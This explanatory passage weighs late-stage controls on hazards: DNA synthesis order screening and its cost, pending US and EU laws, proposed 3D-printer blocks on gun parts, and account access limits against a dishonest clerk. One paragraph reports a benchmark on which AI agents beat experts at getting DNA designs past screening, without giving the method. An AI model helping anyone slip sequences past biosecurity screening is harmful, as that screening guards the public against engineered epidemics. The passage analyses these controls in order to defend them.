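For biological hazards, the most important late-stage check happens at the companies that make DNA to order. The company compares the genetic sequence a customer sends as text with sequences from dangerous organisms. If they match, a specialist reviews who the customer is and why they need the material, then approves or refuses the order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design becomes a physical molecule.

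Restricting supplies still works when someone has planned everything at home with an open-weight model. It applies when they buy materials, a stage the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left out.

False matches are manageable. Suppose companies receive a million legitimate orders a year and the screening wrongly flags 1% of them. If a specialist earning $60 an hour needs half an hour to check each one, the 10,000 checks cost $300,000, or 30 cents per legitimate order. False matches also delay honest customers' orders, but a wait of a few days is tolerable when the aim is to prevent an epidemic.

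Evasion is more worrying, because screening has been voluntary in the United States and a malicious buyer needs only one seller that doesn't screen. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on February 4, 2026, would make companies screen orders and verify customers' identities. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), it was unclear that spring whether the bill would advance in the following 6 to 18 months. The European Commission proposed its own screening requirements in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Buyers can order from abroad, so each law would be more effective if the other passed too.

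AI could also weaken screening. Most systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design dissimilar sequences with the same function. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark on which every AI agent tested did better than the median expert at getting designs past screening, though this doesn't show that the designs would work in a living organism. NTI reports that current proposals recommend exploring methods that screen sequences by function instead. DNA-making machines that fit on a laboratory bench are another gap, since their owners don't have to order each sequence.

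Checks on customers are useful here because they don't depend on recognizing the sequence. They would flag a clerk at a wholesale firm who orders viral DNA, because the clerk has no laboratory and no good reason to want it. A technician at a biotechnology company would easily pass the same check, so the employer could require a second person to approve each order, as many firms do with large payments.

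Some researchers object that screening orders reveals confidential work to the seller, but the seller needs the sequence anyway to make it, so the checks mainly add information about the customer. Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, because buyers planning an attack are very rare and those who are deterred never place an order. The case for screening rests on its low cost and on how bad an epidemic would be.

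### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

In early 2026, New York's governor and legislators in Washington State and California proposed that 3D printers should detect and block designs for firearm parts. The proposal resembles DNA screening but has more problems.

DNA companies can have a specialist look at a doubtful order, but a printer in someone's garage has to screen designs automatically. Many gun parts are tubes, springs and small blocks that resemble parts of ordinary machines. If one print in 100,000 is a gun part, a printer that refuses all gun parts and 1% of harmless prints will refuse about 1,000 harmless prints for each gun part. If someone reviewed the refusals remotely, hobbyists and small companies would have to send their designs to a stranger. This would be more intrusive than reviewing a DNA order, because they would otherwise have shown the designs to nobody.

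The rule is also easier to evade. Millions of existing printers have no such check, and a determined owner can change a printer's software. The rule might still stop a teenager who downloads a design on impulse. But printed guns add to a country where factory-made guns are common, so the rule could prevent much less harm than controls on engineered viruses could. On current evidence, requiring every printer to check for gun parts is hard to justify.

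Such a check would also miss accidental hazards like the clerk's shelf bracket, because its shape looks harmless. A workplace rule would work better, such as requiring an engineer to approve any printed part before it carries a heavy load or protects a person. Employees could still print prototypes, cable clips and desk ornaments without approval.

### Hazards that a late gate can't stop

Restricting publication works for accidents because the builder has no reason to avoid the restriction. A clerk who builds a tracker wants it to be safe and will usually accept a private default, a scan or a short wait for approval. Restricting supplies also suits hazards that depend on scarce materials, because even someone who wants to get around the restriction still needs the material.

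Neither reason applies to someone who attacks strangers with software. The man who broke into 14 companies ran his agents on a server he had taken over, where nobody could have asked him to request approval. A criminal who wants to publish a fake bank page can rent space from any careless host. Lovable told Axios that it had started to review and remove the phishing sites Red Access found, but they were already online by then. Almost every attacker gets around a gate on publication, so under the earlier formula it prevents almost nothing. The intended victim has the last chance to stop such an attack, by installing updates and watching the network.

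The dishonest clerk doesn't need to publish anything either, but the customer data is in the firm's system, so the firm can limit access to it. If the clerk's account can open at most 100 customer records a day, including through any program that uses the account, copying all 40,000 would take 400 working days.
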